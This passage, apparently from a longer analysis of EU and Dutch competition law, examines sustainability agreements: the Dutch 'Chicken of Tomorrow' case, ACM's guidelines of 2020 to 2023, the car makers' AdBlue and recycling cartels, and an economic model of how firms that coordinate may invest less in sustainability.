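Poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed in February 2013 that from 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met a new minimum standard, the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would be a slower-growing breed, kept at 19 instead of 21 to a square metre, with more litter and at least six hours of unbroken darkness. The standard also included rules on antibiotics, soy feed and emissions. Supermarkets remained free to sell chicken raised to higher standards. The agreement did not cover butchers, market stalls or exports, but supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought.

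ACM found that the agreement restricted competition because shoppers could no longer buy regular chicken in a supermarket. It published its analysis on 26 January 2015 (van der Veer, 2015, *Valuing Sustainability?*). This time the main benefit was to animals, and no table of shadow prices exists for chicken welfare. ACM therefore measured willingness to pay, the most that consumers would pay for the improvement.

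*Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014), a report by ACM's economists and researchers at Tilburg University, describes the survey. Members of 1,603 households first read about how farmers keep chickens. Each then answered 15 questions, choosing one of two kinds of chicken fillet or neither each time. The fillets differed in seven features, including price, how long the bird had lived, how much space it had and whether it could go outdoors.

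From these choices a statistical model estimates how strongly each feature attracts or deters buyers. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of one euro on the price expresses it in money:

willingness to pay = − (effect of the feature) ÷ (effect of €1 on the price)

Access to the outdoors had an effect of 0.625 and an extra euro had an effect of −0.284, so outdoor access was worth €2.20 per 500 grams. But the Chicken of Tomorrow would not go outdoors. Of the features in the survey, it differed from regular chicken only in living five days longer, worth about 11.5 cents, and in being kept with two fewer birds per square metre, worth about 22.5 cents. Together, these differences were worth 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents per kilogram.

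Lower emissions of ammonia and fine particles added 14 cents per kilogram. The reduction in antibiotics added nothing, because the sector was going to reach that target without the agreement. The benefits totalled 82 cents per kilogram of fillet against an added cost of €1.46, so ACM concluded that consumers would be worse off.

### How firm the chicken figures are

The €1.46 is the weaker side of this comparison. Van Horne, the agricultural economist who calculated it, had estimated an extra cost of 22.2 cents per kilogram of live bird. Only 16% of the bird is fillet, and he assigned the whole cost to the fillet that supermarkets sell. Pluimveeweb's trade press article *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen* reports his objections to how ACM used the result. He said that it was a cost to the supermarkets, which might not pass all of it on to shoppers, and that if they did, they would spread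 it over legs, wings and other products as well.

The agreement would have broken even had fillet buyers borne 56% of the cost. But shifting the rest to people who buy drumsticks would still have left consumers paying it. Drumstick buyers presumably also care somewhat about how chickens live, and ACM did not count that benefit. A fair calculation would have compared the costs and benefits of the whole bird, and it is unclear which would have been larger.

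The calculation may have underestimated the benefits of the agreement. Respondents would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams for a type of chicken that many other people also bought. Mulder and colleagues suggest that this is because someone who pays for better chicken alone achieves almost nothing for chickens in general, which is close to the argument for a collective agreement. But the 75 cents made no difference in their calculation, because many people buy regular chicken too and both kinds were credited with the same amount. If respondents cared about the number of buyers only when the chicken was an improvement, the benefits would have been at least €1.50 per kilogram higher and the agreement would have passed comfortably. The published model cannot show whether they did, because it assumes that popularity is worth the same for good and bad chicken.

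Other results suggest that the survey, if anything, overestimated willingness to pay. Respondents were apparently willing to pay almost €12 more per kilogram for chicken with one star of the Better Life label, run by the Dutch animal protection society. Shops charged only about €3 more for it, yet few people bought it. ACM took this as a sign that shoppers lacked information. It could equally be a sign that people say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. Mulder and colleagues accept that this bias is possible but assume it affects all the options alike, which would leave the differences between them intact.

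### What the supermarkets did on their own

ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary. Supermarkets were already competing over animal welfare and could use better chicken to attract customers, so ACM was not convinced that the first supermarket to move would be at a disadvantage. ACM's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that better information could still achieve a great deal.

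He was largely right about the supermarkets. *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018) reports that every Dutch chain had its own brand along the lines of the Chicken of Tomorrow by July 2017. ACM's 2020 follow-up study, *Welzijn kip van nu en kip van morgen*, found that supermarket chicken was well above the planned minimum and that fresh meat from fast-growing breeds had almost disappeared. It concluded that the agreement had apparently not been needed.

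This is good evidence against the claim that no supermarket could move first, though it does not show what would have happened without the agreement. Bos and colleagues think the shared concept helped the chains standardise their products and explain them to shoppers. The campaign group Wakker Dier had also been attacking supermarkets by name for selling cheap chicken. Shoppers still lost the cheap option, which was the harm ACM had wanted to prevent, but this happened because each chain made its own decision, which competition law allows.

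The coal plants also closed. Wikipedia's *Electricity sector in the Netherlands* reports that three shut at about the time new ones opened in 2015–2016, and that the other two were due to shut by July 2017.

### What Wouters would have asked

ACM used Article 101(3) in both cases because it had found a restriction of competition and would weigh public benefits only under the exemption. It did not discuss *Wouters* in either opinion. *Dierenwelzijn in Nederland; civielrechtelijke regeling voor de 'Kip van Morgen'* (Jochemsen-Vernooij and van der Heul, 2015) reports the reason given in ACM's 2014 policy document, which was that the case law had not made clear which public interests qualify or when a restriction is necessary and proportionate. The two lawyers saw a vicious circle in which firms will not risk a fine by going ahead after a public warning, so no case reaches the courts and the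 law stays unclear.

The minister for economic affairs agreed with them in part. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dijkgraaf (SGP) en Geurts (CDA) aan de Minister* (2015), he confirmed to parliament that ACM had to take *Wouters* into account when it applied the prohibition, but he left the assessment to ACM. He had also written to the European competition commissioner asking for more room for sustainability agreements under the exception.

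Under *Wouters* the chicken agreement would not have needed to make shoppers better off. ACM would have asked whether animal welfare is a legitimate objective. It very probably is, since Article 13 TFEU requires the EU and its member states to pay regard to it. Parties must still justify their objective, however, and in 2009 a Dutch appeal court rejected a *Wouters* defence from breeders of Frisian horses who had not properly done so. ACM would then have asked whether the supermarkets could have improved the chickens' lives as effectively with less harm to competition. Jochemsen-Vernooij and van der Heul argue that they could not, because without a binding agreement some chain would always try to gain by selling the cheaper chicken. That was a reasonable belief in 2015, and it might have satisfied the lenient test of 2002, though probably not the stricter wording in *ROGON*.

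Proportionality would have been hard to judge. By Mulder and colleagues' figures, the agreement would have cost shoppers about €80 million a year and changed the lives of roughly 15 million chickens at any one time. The animal welfare experts they consulted expected a slight improvement at best, although Van Horne said experts at the same university were much more positive. A court applying *Wouters* would have had no common unit for comparing the cost to shoppers with the benefit to chickens, whereas willingness to pay, whatever its faults, provides one.

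An authority today would also have to decide whether the agreement restricted competition by object. Jochemsen-Vernooij and van der Heul say it did not, because it only set purchasing conditions and farmers could still raise as many regular chickens as they liked for other customers. They point to a similar earlier agreement by supermarkets to stop buying pork from pigs castrated without anaesthetic. In an informal opinion of 2008, ACM's predecessor saw no obvious restriction in that agreement, but its cost was only 3 cents per kilogram and was temporary.

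The coal agreement would have fared worse. As a joint shutdown of capacity, it would probably count as a restriction by object and so fall outside the exception. Even if the exception had been available, the agreement would have failed. If the objective was to protect the climate, the closures were unsuitable because the emissions would have moved elsewhere under the cap. If the objective was cleaner Dutch air, other measures could have achieved the same reductions in nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide for about €25 million a year, based on ACM's shadow prices. That is a third of what the closures would have added to electricity bills.

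### Who decides what the public wants

The government was a party to the Energy Agreement, and its advisory body, the Social and Economic Council, had brokered it. Many people therefore found it strange that the competition authority, ACM, could object. DutchNews' *Closing coal-fired power stations breaks competition law* (2013) reports that the council criticised ACM but said it would look for a lawful way to mothball the plants. Critics said that ACM should have assessed the whole agreement and that it had counted far too few of the benefits.

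A month later, ACM board member Don replied in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market restricts competition*. He wrote that ACM had not judged whether the closures were good for society, only whether the restriction was necessary and whether the benefits made up for what buyers lost. Benefits to anyone else therefore could not count. If they did, he argued, producers could choose a public interest for themselves and harm their customers in its name. In his view, making some people pay for benefits to others is a political decision, which the government can take through legislation.

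His argument is strongest where the firms gain. The coal producers' remaining plants would have earned the higher electricity price, and the end of a tax on coal depended on the closures, as Duurzaamnieuws reported. It is weaker as an account of how the plan came about, because environmental groups and ministers had endorsed this public interest too. The government had also publicly supported cooperation on animal welfare, and it regretted ACM's opinion on the chicken agreement. But it had not required either agreement by law. If ministers can lift the prohibition by welcoming a plan, buyers lose the protection of Article 101 without a vote in parliament.

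The other main criticism is that willingness to pay measures the wrong thing. Bos and colleagues argue that it counts a chicken's suffering only to the extent that shoppers care about it, and that people judge differently as citizens than as consumers. Motivaction's *Factsheet Publieksonderzoek Kip van morgen* provides some evidence for the second point. It reports a poll in which 65% of Dutch people were positive about the agreement and 4% were negative, though respondents did not have to pay the extra €1.46 per kilogram that the chicken would have cost.

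Still, the criticism that animals have interests of their own seems right, and a better survey would not answer it. If nobody cared about chickens, consumers' willingness to pay for their welfare would be zero, but the birds would suffer just as much. However, Article 101(3) requires a fair share of the benefits for consumers, and chickens are not consumers. In 2020 ACM proposed counting benefits to society as a whole for some agreements that reduce environmental damage, but it did not extend this to animal welfare (Raedts, van den Berg and Pliego Selie, 2020, *ACM Guidelines on competition law and sustainability*).

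## The Dutch authority's guidance, 2020 to 2023

After the coal and chicken opinions, the Dutch government and ACM looked for ways to allow more sustainability agreements. ACM published draft guidelines in July 2020, revised them in January 2021 and replaced them with a final policy in October 2023. It proposed a more generous reading of the fair-share condition in Article 101(3), and only for agreements that reduce environmental damage, though it is often credited with creating an exception for agreements with a green purpose. By 2023 it had turned what remained of this proposal into a policy on when to enforce the law.

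### The minister's rule of 2016

The government first tried to change how ACM applies the exemption. The Dutch minister for economic affairs can issue policy rules on this, and after the two opinions the minister, Kamp, held a consultation on a new one. It would have required ACM to consider an agreement's effects on society as a whole, not only on the product's users. Kamp wrote in a letter to parliament, *Duurzame ontwikkeling en beleid* (2016), that most respondents liked the proposal, but that ACM and the European Commission both thought parts of it did not fit EU competition law. ACM told him that it could not apply the rule without breaking that law, so he weakened it.

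The version that the minister for economic affairs (2016) finally adopted required ACM to count benefits to society under the first condition of the exemption, which is about better production and economic progress. Under the fair-share condition, ACM counted only benefits to users, including long-term ones, and the explanatory notes required that users end up no worse off. This helped firms very little, because an agreement has to meet all four conditions. The wood-stain makers could prove that a clean river is a benefit but would still fail the fair-share condition. The rule was more useful on indispensability, where ACM had to consider the customers and profits a firm might lose by acting alone.

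Kamp also considered using *Wouters*. The consultation had asked whether the rule should rest partly on Article 6(1) of the Dutch Competition Act, the national version of the prohibition. The energy company Eneco answered that it should, because preventing climate change is a legitimate aim. A year earlier Kamp had asked the European competition commissioner for more room under the *Wouters* exception, but in his letter to parliament he rejected it as a basis for Dutch rules. The known judgments concerned sport and the legal profession and depended on their facts. A Dutch rule would have had to generalise from them and guess which criteria mattered for sustainability. If a court disagreed, it would set the rule aside, and firms that had relied on it could be fined. Kamp thought this risk was considerable.

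His caution looks sensible in hindsight, because anyone drafting a Dutch rule in 2016 would hardly have foreseen that the exception would stop covering restrictions by object in December 2023. Instead of drafting such a rule, he chose to prepare a bill that would let the government turn firms' initiatives into binding law.

### What ACM placed outside the prohibition

In July 2020 ACM published the first draft of its *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*. According to the draft, an agreement can be anticompetitive, and so fall under the prohibition, even if it aims to cut pollution or reduce harm to people, animals or nature.

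ACM then listed several kinds of agreement that usually fall outside the prohibition. Firms may adopt a joint target if each decides for itself what to contribute. They may create a code of conduct or a label if access is fair and members can still sell products that do not comply. They may stop selling a less sustainable product if this does not appreciably affect prices or the range on offer, and they may launch a new product together if none of them has the know-how or scale to do it alone. These agreements are lawful because they do little or no harm to competition, so ACM didn't need to rely on their purpose.

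It treated agreements to obey the law differently. If the sole purpose of an agreement is to make firms, their suppliers or their distributors respect the laws of the countries where they do business, it falls outside the prohibition. In ACM's example, wood processors with 90% of the Dutch market agree to prevent illegal logging and human-rights violations in Asia, Latin America and Africa. The standards they follow are those in the national laws of the producing countries. ACM went through the agreement clause by clause:

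| Clause | ACM's assessment |
|---|---|
| Buy only from regions on a jointly managed "green list" | Outside the prohibition, because it is reasonably necessary |
| Publish the names of suppliers and regions | Not necessary, and competitors could learn too much about one another; sending the names to a central organisation is enough |
| Pay 1.5% of turnover into a fund for enforcement | Outside the prohibition, because the scheme has costs to cover |
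| Use a common label | May fall outside, because it helps buyers compare products |
| Add a fixed surcharge to the selling price | Not necessary, because each firm can decide whether to pass on its costs |

This resembles the reasoning in *Wouters*. ACM identified an objective, asked whether each restriction was necessary for it, and did not require buyers to gain. But it cited no judgment, and the only objective it accepted was compliance with existing rules. The processors may no longer compete by selling illegally logged timber, but Article 101 is not really meant to protect that kind of competition. The wood-stain makers could not use this category if their solvent was legal, and the Dutch supermarkets could not use it because farmers were allowed to keep regular chickens.

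In January 2021 ACM rewrote the category in its revised *Guidelines Sustainability agreements* to cover standards for doing business outside Europe, particularly in developing countries. These could include international standards that national law had not fully adopted. ACM had in mind Dutch covenants in which companies agree on arrangements for child labour, living wages and the right to form a union. A covenant that specifies how to apply sufficiently concrete and binding international standards falls outside the prohibition. If it goes further than the standard, or if it is unclear how far the standard is binding under Dutch law, ACM would assess it individually.

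This is probably the closest ACM came to a public-interest exception, but it is much narrower than *Wouters* because the firms have to take their objective from a treaty or a law.

### What ACM wrote about Wouters

The first draft does not mention *Wouters* in its text or endnotes. Some of the 27 responses to ACM's consultation described the *Wouters* exception as a suitable, or more suitable, route for sustainability agreements. ACM replied in its *Accompanying memo to the second draft version of the Guidelines on Sustainability* that it had considered the exception but found it too undeveloped to comment on.

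ACM added a paragraph on this case law to the second draft, with an endnote that lists *Wouters*, *Meca-Medina* and two judgments of 2013. It wrote that it "does not rule out" that the case law also applies to sustainability agreements, but that the doctrine was not clear enough for it to interpret. ACM considered the exemption particularly suitable because the exemption allows a structured comparison of an agreement's benefits with its effects on competition.

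The rest of the second draft does not depend on *Wouters*. ACM left open whether the exception could apply to an environmental agreement, much as it had in its 2014 policy document, so a firm could not cite ACM as support for using it. But ACM did set out to let a structured comparison count benefits to people other than the firms' customers, without which the comparison would not help firms like the wood-stain makers.

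### Whose benefits count

ACM proposed to depart from the Commission's principle that buyers, as a group, must receive full compensation if an agreement met both of these conditions:

- It reduces environmental damage, which ACM defined in the second draft as damage to the environment from producing or consuming goods and services.
- It helps, efficiently, to meet an international or national standard. In July 2020 this had to be a standard for preventing environmental damage that binds the government. In January 2021 ACM also accepted a concrete policy goal, such as a national target for cutting carbon dioxide.

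Benefits to the rest of society could then count towards the fair share, and buyers did not need full compensation. All other sustainability agreements still had to compensate buyers in full. These included agreements on wages, public health and animal welfare, as well as environmental agreements that were more ambitious than the government's target.

In ACM's example, five producers of a semi-finished product agree to become carbon-neutral within five years, which raises prices by an estimated 7%. The environmental benefits to Dutch society outweigh the price increase, but buyers of the end product make up only 30% of the population, and 30% of the benefits would not cover their loss. The agreement therefore passes on ACM's reading but fails on the strict one. The two readings give different results whenever the cost to buyers is between 30% and 100% of the total benefit.

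On ACM's reading, the wood-stain makers could also qualify for an exemption if a standard or policy goal for river pollution existed and their agreement was an efficient way to help meet it.

ACM gave two reasons for thinking this fair. Buyers' demand for the product "essentially creates the problem" that society has to solve, and buyers enjoy the environmental benefits in the same way as everyone else. The first reason has some moral force, since it is hard to see why people along the river should put up with the solvent to keep wood stain cheap. It is weaker as a reading of the Treaty, because Article 101(3) requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, and causing the problem does not give buyers any of them. Buyers do receive a share by enjoying the environmental benefits, but it may be very small.

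The argument about demand would also apply to chicken, because farmers keep birds in crowded sheds to meet the demand for cheap meat. ACM acknowledged in its memo that respondents had questioned the distinction. It explained in the second draft that environmental damage is a negative externality, a cost to society not included in the price, and wastes scarce natural resources. It thought that agreements on working conditions or animal welfare lacked this element. That is not very convincing, since a child who works in a mine also bears a cost that the price of the metal does not include. A more practical difference is that governments have usable estimates of the value of avoiding a tonne of pollution, but not of reducing a chicken's suffering.

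The link to public targets is the best part of the proposal because it responds to ACM board member Don's earlier worry that producers would choose a public interest for themselves. Under the drafts, the government or parliament would choose it, and ACM argued in the memo that this legitimised leaving buyers partly uncompensated. However, a target does not determine who should pay to meet it. The Dutch parliament had adopted a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 49% by 2030, but it had not decided that buyers of a particular product should pay 7% more to help achieve this.

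ACM had also changed its position. In 2016 it had refused to apply a ministerial rule that counted benefits to society, because it thought this contrary to EU law. In 2020 it proposed to count them itself, though more narrowly. The Netherlands had since adopted a climate law, and its Supreme Court had required the state to cut emissions, but the wording of Article 101(3) had not changed. ACM maintained in the memo that it interpreted EU law correctly and that various experts agreed.

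### Putting a price on the benefits

To compare environmental benefits with higher prices, ACM kept using the shadow prices from its coal opinion, which it now also called environmental prices. The second draft bases these prices on either the cost of meeting a policy target (prevention costs) or the damage the pollution does.

Prevention costs also help to show whether an agreement is efficient. Suppose the government would have to spend €100 a tonne on other measures to reach its carbon target. An agreement that saves 10,000 tonnes a year is then worth €1 million a year. If it costs buyers €800,000 a year, it cuts carbon more cheaply than the measures it replaces, and ACM would treat that as a sign of efficiency. If the buyers are 30% of the population, their share of the benefit is €300,000, so they still lose €500,000 a year.

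ACM accepted a description of the benefits instead of such a calculation if the firms together held no more than 30% of the market, because competition from the other firms would then protect buyers. A description was also enough if the benefits were clearly larger than the harm. ACM gave the example of soft-drink companies that agree to use packaging with recycled material, which raises a small part of their costs for a limited time.

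Environmental prices usually can't be used to value animal welfare, so ACM kept willingness to pay as a measure. In another of its examples, five slaughterhouses with 80% of Dutch pork sales agree to sell only pork from pigs that have lived in better conditions. The price of pork rises by 10% at first and is still almost 5% higher after ten years. Consumers are willing to pay only 3% more on average, so the agreement fails ACM's test.

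Under the new reading, ACM would probably still have rejected both of the agreements it had turned down. The chicken agreement mainly concerned animal welfare. In the coal case, ACM had already counted the benefits of cleaner air to Dutch society as a whole, and the EU emissions cap would still have ruled out the carbon savings. ACM specified that the five producers in its carbon-neutral example were outside the EU's emissions trading system. The proposal would mostly have helped industries outside that system whose customers are a small part of the public.

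Some economists objected in the consultation that ACM was too quick to assume that firms need an agreement. Firms that agree on a green standard have less reason to compete for customers who want greener products. The history of Dutch supermarket chicken supports this objection, since every chain improved its chicken without the agreement. ACM responded in the memo that an agreement is necessary only to the extent that it solves a market failure. If shoppers would pay more for sustainable products but distrust the claims on the packet, a joint certification scheme is enough. ACM also added a rule that an environmental agreement may not cost users more than a forthcoming government measure with a similar aim.

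### The promise not to fine

In both drafts, ACM promised not to fine firms that had published their agreement and followed the guidelines in good faith, even if the agreement later turned out to break the law. ACM explained when it announced the first draft that it would instead ask them to change the agreement. The promise also covered firms that had discussed their plans with ACM well in advance, provided ACM had not identified any major risks at that stage.

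In January 2021 ACM decided not to finalise the guidelines while the European debate continued. It used the second draft to set its enforcement priorities and promised not to fine firms that clearly followed the draft in good faith. ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, described the draft as "a broader interpretation of the European rules for specific situations" in ACM's *Guidelines on sustainability agreements are ready for further European coordination*. He wanted the Commission and other countries to enforce the rules in the same way.

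ACM's promise was most useful to firms that worked only in the Netherlands, because ACM could not bind the Commission, the courts or other national authorities. An agreement that breaks Article 101 is void even if no one is fined, so its members are free to leave, and customers can still sue for damages. Respondents had warned ACM that international companies would find it hard to use the guidelines without knowing whether the Commission and the European courts supported them.

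ACM's *Second draft version*, its web page for the guidelines, lists several plans that ACM approved of in this period. In February 2022 ACM told system operators, the companies that run energy networks, that they could work together to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In June it issued a no-action letter on an agreement between Shell and TotalEnergies about storing carbon dioxide in the North Sea. In July it took a favourable view of soft-drink suppliers' plan to stop using plastic handles. This plan resembles an example ACM had given in 2020, in which firms agree to drop a type of packaging with little effect on prices or choice.

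### The Policy Rule of 2023

The Commission published new guidelines in 2023 with a chapter on sustainability agreements. It still expects buyers to receive full compensation and did not adopt ACM's reading of the fair share. On 4 October ACM replaced its drafts with a Policy Rule that follows the Commission's approach. Snoep explained in ACM's *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals* that it did so because many of these agreements can affect trade between member states. The state secretary for economic affairs and climate (2023) withdrew the 2016 ministerial rule in the same week because the Commission's guidelines now provided the missing clarity.

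A Dutch policy rule is a different kind of document from the guidelines that ACM had drafted. In guidelines ACM explains how it interprets the law, and in a policy rule it explains how it will use its powers. Besides following the Commission, ACM announced that it would not take enforcement action in two further situations:

- Firms agree to comply with a binding national or European sustainability rule that the authorities do not, or cannot, fully implement or enforce. ACM gives waste recycling as an example, and on the same day it published a letter about a recycling initiative by waste collectors.
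- Firms agree to achieve an environmental goal efficiently, such as a reduction in carbon dioxide, and consumers receive "an appreciable and objective part of the benefits".

The policy on unenforced rules takes roughly the same approach to Dutch and European law that ACM proposed for foreign logging laws in 2020. The policy on environmental goals keeps part of ACM's old reading of the fair share. Consumers must receive a real part of the benefits, but ACM does not require that part to make up for everything they lose. The producers in its carbon-neutral example might still qualify, because their buyers would receive 30% of the benefits. The wood-stain makers would have more trouble, since their customers receive only 2%.

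This is formally compatible with the Commission's guidelines, because ACM no longer claims that such agreements meet Article 101(3), and an authority with limited staff may decide which infringements to pursue. In practice, ACM will not pursue some agreements that the Commission would consider unlawful. *Sustainability and Competition* (Kuipers, Beetstra and van Roosmalen, 2023), by three competition lawyers at Bird & Bird, concludes that ACM toned down its ambitions after failing to persuade the Commission. It also observes that most initiatives ACM had seen could be assessed under existing law, so that a sceptic might doubt how much the policy matters. Lexgo's *Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation* warns that companies may still face uneven enforcement across Europe because authorities can differ over the fair share for consumers. For example, ACM's assurance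 would cover a company's sales in Rotterdam but not its sales of the same product in Antwerp.

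## Car makers' cartels and the economic case against green agreements

The parties to the washing machine, coal and chicken agreements all said they wanted to do more for the environment or for animals. In 2021 and 2025, the Commission fined car makers for agreements that held back environmental efforts. Some economists expect many supposedly green agreements to have a similar result. They argue that firms have less reason to spend money on sustainability when they stop competing over it.

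### The AdBlue tanks

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a urea solution called AdBlue from a separate tank into the exhaust gas. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Representatives of Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche discussed such matters at regular meetings of what they called the "circle of five", according to *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, an account of the case by the law firm Portolano Cavallo. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of the official summary, reports that on 25 June 2009 they agreed on small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres,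 which meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres for most makers.

The makers knew that in some real driving conditions their cars could clean exhaust better than the law required by using more AdBlue, but they signalled to one another that they would not try to do this. They also exchanged figures on tank sizes, ranges and assumed consumption, which gave each a good idea of what the others' systems could do. Euronews (2021) reported that this removed the threat that one maker's cars would clean exhaust better than the others'.

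The makers never introduced a uniform tank, and the tanks they fitted stayed much larger than those they had discussed. In October 2014 they accepted that they would not agree on a common size. The Commission still classed the conduct as a restriction by object, and Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) points out that such an infringement does not require the parties to carry out their agreement. Their conduct limited technical development, which Article 101(1) expressly mentions. The makers had told the Commission that their meetings raised no competition issues, but they advertised the environmental performance of their cars, and in internal documents they treated AdBlue refills as something customers cared about.

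The Commission fined Volkswagen, with Audi and Porsche, about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. For each company, the Commission started with 16% of its 2013 sales of diesel cars with SCR systems, multiplied this by the 5.27 years of the infringement, and added another 16% as a deterrent, for a total of roughly one year of those sales. It then took off 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and a further 10% because the makers had settled. Volkswagen also received a 45% reduction for its cooperation.

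The case proves less about pollution than the size of the fines might suggest. According to its press release, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, the Commission did not determine whether the cars met the legal standard or did better. It found no sign that the makers had coordinated the illegal devices that cheated emissions tests, and it dropped a related allegation about petrol cars for lack of evidence. Because the makers admitted the infringement, the EU courts had little occasion to examine how the Commission classified it.

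The small tanks also made the cars lighter, which reduces fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions. The makers could have presented the same plan as an agreement to protect the climate, so an authority can't tell whether an agreement is green by looking at only one kind of pollution.

### Recycling as a "non-competitive issue"

A directive of 2000 required car makers to ensure that the last owner of a scrap car could hand it in for free, and to pay the costs if necessary. It also required them to inform consumers about how recyclable their new cars were. The Commission found that 16 manufacturers and their European association, ACEA, colluded on both subjects between May 2002 and September 2017. Its press release of April 2025, which appears in Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, describes two kinds of conduct:

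- The makers agreed not to pay the firms that dismantle scrap cars, on the ground that dismantling was profitable enough already. They called this the "Zero-Treatment-Cost" strategy.
- They agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled material a new car contained. The aim was to keep buyers from considering recycling when they chose a car.

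The first agreement is close to ordinary price-fixing by buyers, with the price set at zero. The second is more relevant to sustainability agreements. The Commission treated the two as one continuous infringement and imposed fines totalling about €458 million. EUbusiness lists fines of €127.7 million for Volkswagen, €23.6 million for Toyota and a lump sum of €500,000 for ACEA, which had organised many of the meetings. Mercedes-Benz reported the cartel and escaped a fine of about €35 million. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined companies more than £77 million the same day for similar conduct in the United Kingdom, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2025).

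The CMA's decision, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), sets out the evidence and classes both agreements as restrictions by object under British law. At an ACEA meeting on 29 May 2002, one participant reminded the others that the industry regarded recycling as "no competitive issue". The makers put this in writing in 2007 in the ELV (end-of-life vehicle) Charta, agreeing to avoid a "competitive race" in publishing recycling figures. They watched one another's advertisements for years and complained when a company seemed to break the agreement.

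Renault regarded its use of recycled materials as a competitive issue and wanted to keep advertising it. The other car makers granted it an exception, and the Commission later reduced Renault's fine for this reason. Renault's request suggests that at least one maker thought some buyers cared about recycled materials.

The agreement stopped companies from advertising a more recyclable car, but not from building one. A maker that can't advertise an improvement earns less from it, though, so a limit on advertising can work much like a limit on the improvement itself. A note of a meeting that Opel attended records that producers should not exceed the legal targets, 85% for recyclability and 95% for recoverability, in case legislators raised them. A producer whose figures came out higher was supposed to recalculate. But this is only one note, and the infringement the CMA found concerns advertising,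 so the note doesn't establish that the industry had agreed to make its cars less recyclable.

### A common minimum and a common ceiling

Much of the car makers' technical cooperation was lawful. On the day of the 2021 decision, the head of the Commission's competition department sent them a letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) about cooperation that his department saw no reason to investigate further. The table shows most of that cooperation.

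| Cooperation | Why the department had no objection |
|---|---|
| Software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each maker programmed it separately for its own models |
| Joint development of liquid SCR systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Uniform filler neck for the tank | Every bottle and pump fits, which saves money |
| Joint specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each maker could demand more |
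| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could supply one product for all cars, and the cleaning did not suffer |
| Planning of refill infrastructure | The makers shared only anonymous, aggregated data |
| Common position on future laws | They could use it to influence legislation, but not to coordinate their conduct on the market |

The department also accepted discussion of warnings that tell a driver to refill the tank, since customers were unlikely to choose a car for its warning light. The letter was not a formal Commission decision, but its reasoning is clear enough. In the 2025 case, the Commission identified no harmless cooperation in its press release. On the same day, however, it began to examine how European companies buy and recycle critical raw materials, to support cooperation that respects competition law.

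The joint specifications for parts best show the difference between a common minimum and a common ceiling. Firms that agree on a minimum can still win customers by doing better, whereas a ceiling removes that reward for improvement. The legislature set the emissions standard as a minimum, and the car makers turned it into a ceiling by agreeing not to do better than it required. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, drew the same distinction when she warned companies not to "limit the full potential of any type of technology", as Ashurst reports.

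The washing machine and chicken agreements both set minimum standards, so the parties remained free to sell something better. That sets them apart from the car makers' agreements, but it doesn't make them lawful, because a minimum standard still takes the cheapest product away from buyers. A minimum can also work as a ceiling if the parties understand that nobody will go beyond it. One sign of this, seen in the ELV Charta, is that firms monitor and criticise one another for doing too well.

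### Why firms that agree on sustainability may invest less

The economists Schinkel and Spiegel modelled this problem in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017). In their model, buyers value sustainable products, and firms first choose how much to invest in sustainability and then choose their output or price. Firms that coordinate only their investment invest less than firms that compete, and consumers are worse off.

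For example, suppose Alder and Birch are the only two makers of a paint. Each sells 100,000 tins a year and earns €2 on each tin. A cleaner formula would cost each firm €60,000 a year, however many tins it sells. Buyers prefer the cleaner paint at the same price, so if only one firm adopts it, that firm takes 40,000 tins of sales from the other.

| Choice | Alder's profit | Birch's profit |
|---|---|---|
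| Both keep the old formula | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Only Alder adopts the cleaner one | €220,000 | €120,000 |
| Both adopt the cleaner one | €140,000 | €140,000 |

The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If Birch keeps the old formula, Alder earns €20,000 more by adopting the cleaner one.
2. If Birch adopts it, Alder again earns €20,000 more by following, because it keeps the customers it would have lost.
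3. Birch is in the same position, so under competition both adopt it.
4. Once both have done so, neither has gained any customers, and each is €60,000 poorer than before.
5. If they may agree on the formula, they will therefore agree to keep the old one.

Each firm invests partly to take sales from the other, and that motive disappears when they coordinate. In reality, a cleaner product may also attract new buyers. If it does, firms that coordinate would still invest, but less than competitors would.

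The objection applies to agreements that fix the level of sustainability, whether openly or through an understanding that nobody will exceed it. It mostly doesn't apply to agreements that set a true minimum. Suppose Alder and Birch only promise to use a formula at least as clean as the old one. Each can still earn €20,000 more by using the cleaner formula, so both adopt it.

### When an agreement on prices could reverse the result

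Schinkel and Spiegel also found that firms invest more in sustainability if they coordinate their prices or output but keep competing on sustainability. Suppose the cleaner formula costs €100,000 a year. A firm that adopted it alone would win sales of 40,000 tins, worth only €80,000 in profit, so neither firm adopts it. If the firms then agree to raise prices, so that each earns €3.50 a tin and sells 90,000 tins, the same 40,000 tins are worth €140,000 in profit. Each firm now adopts the cleaner formula and ends up with €215,000, slightly more than the €200,000 it had before.

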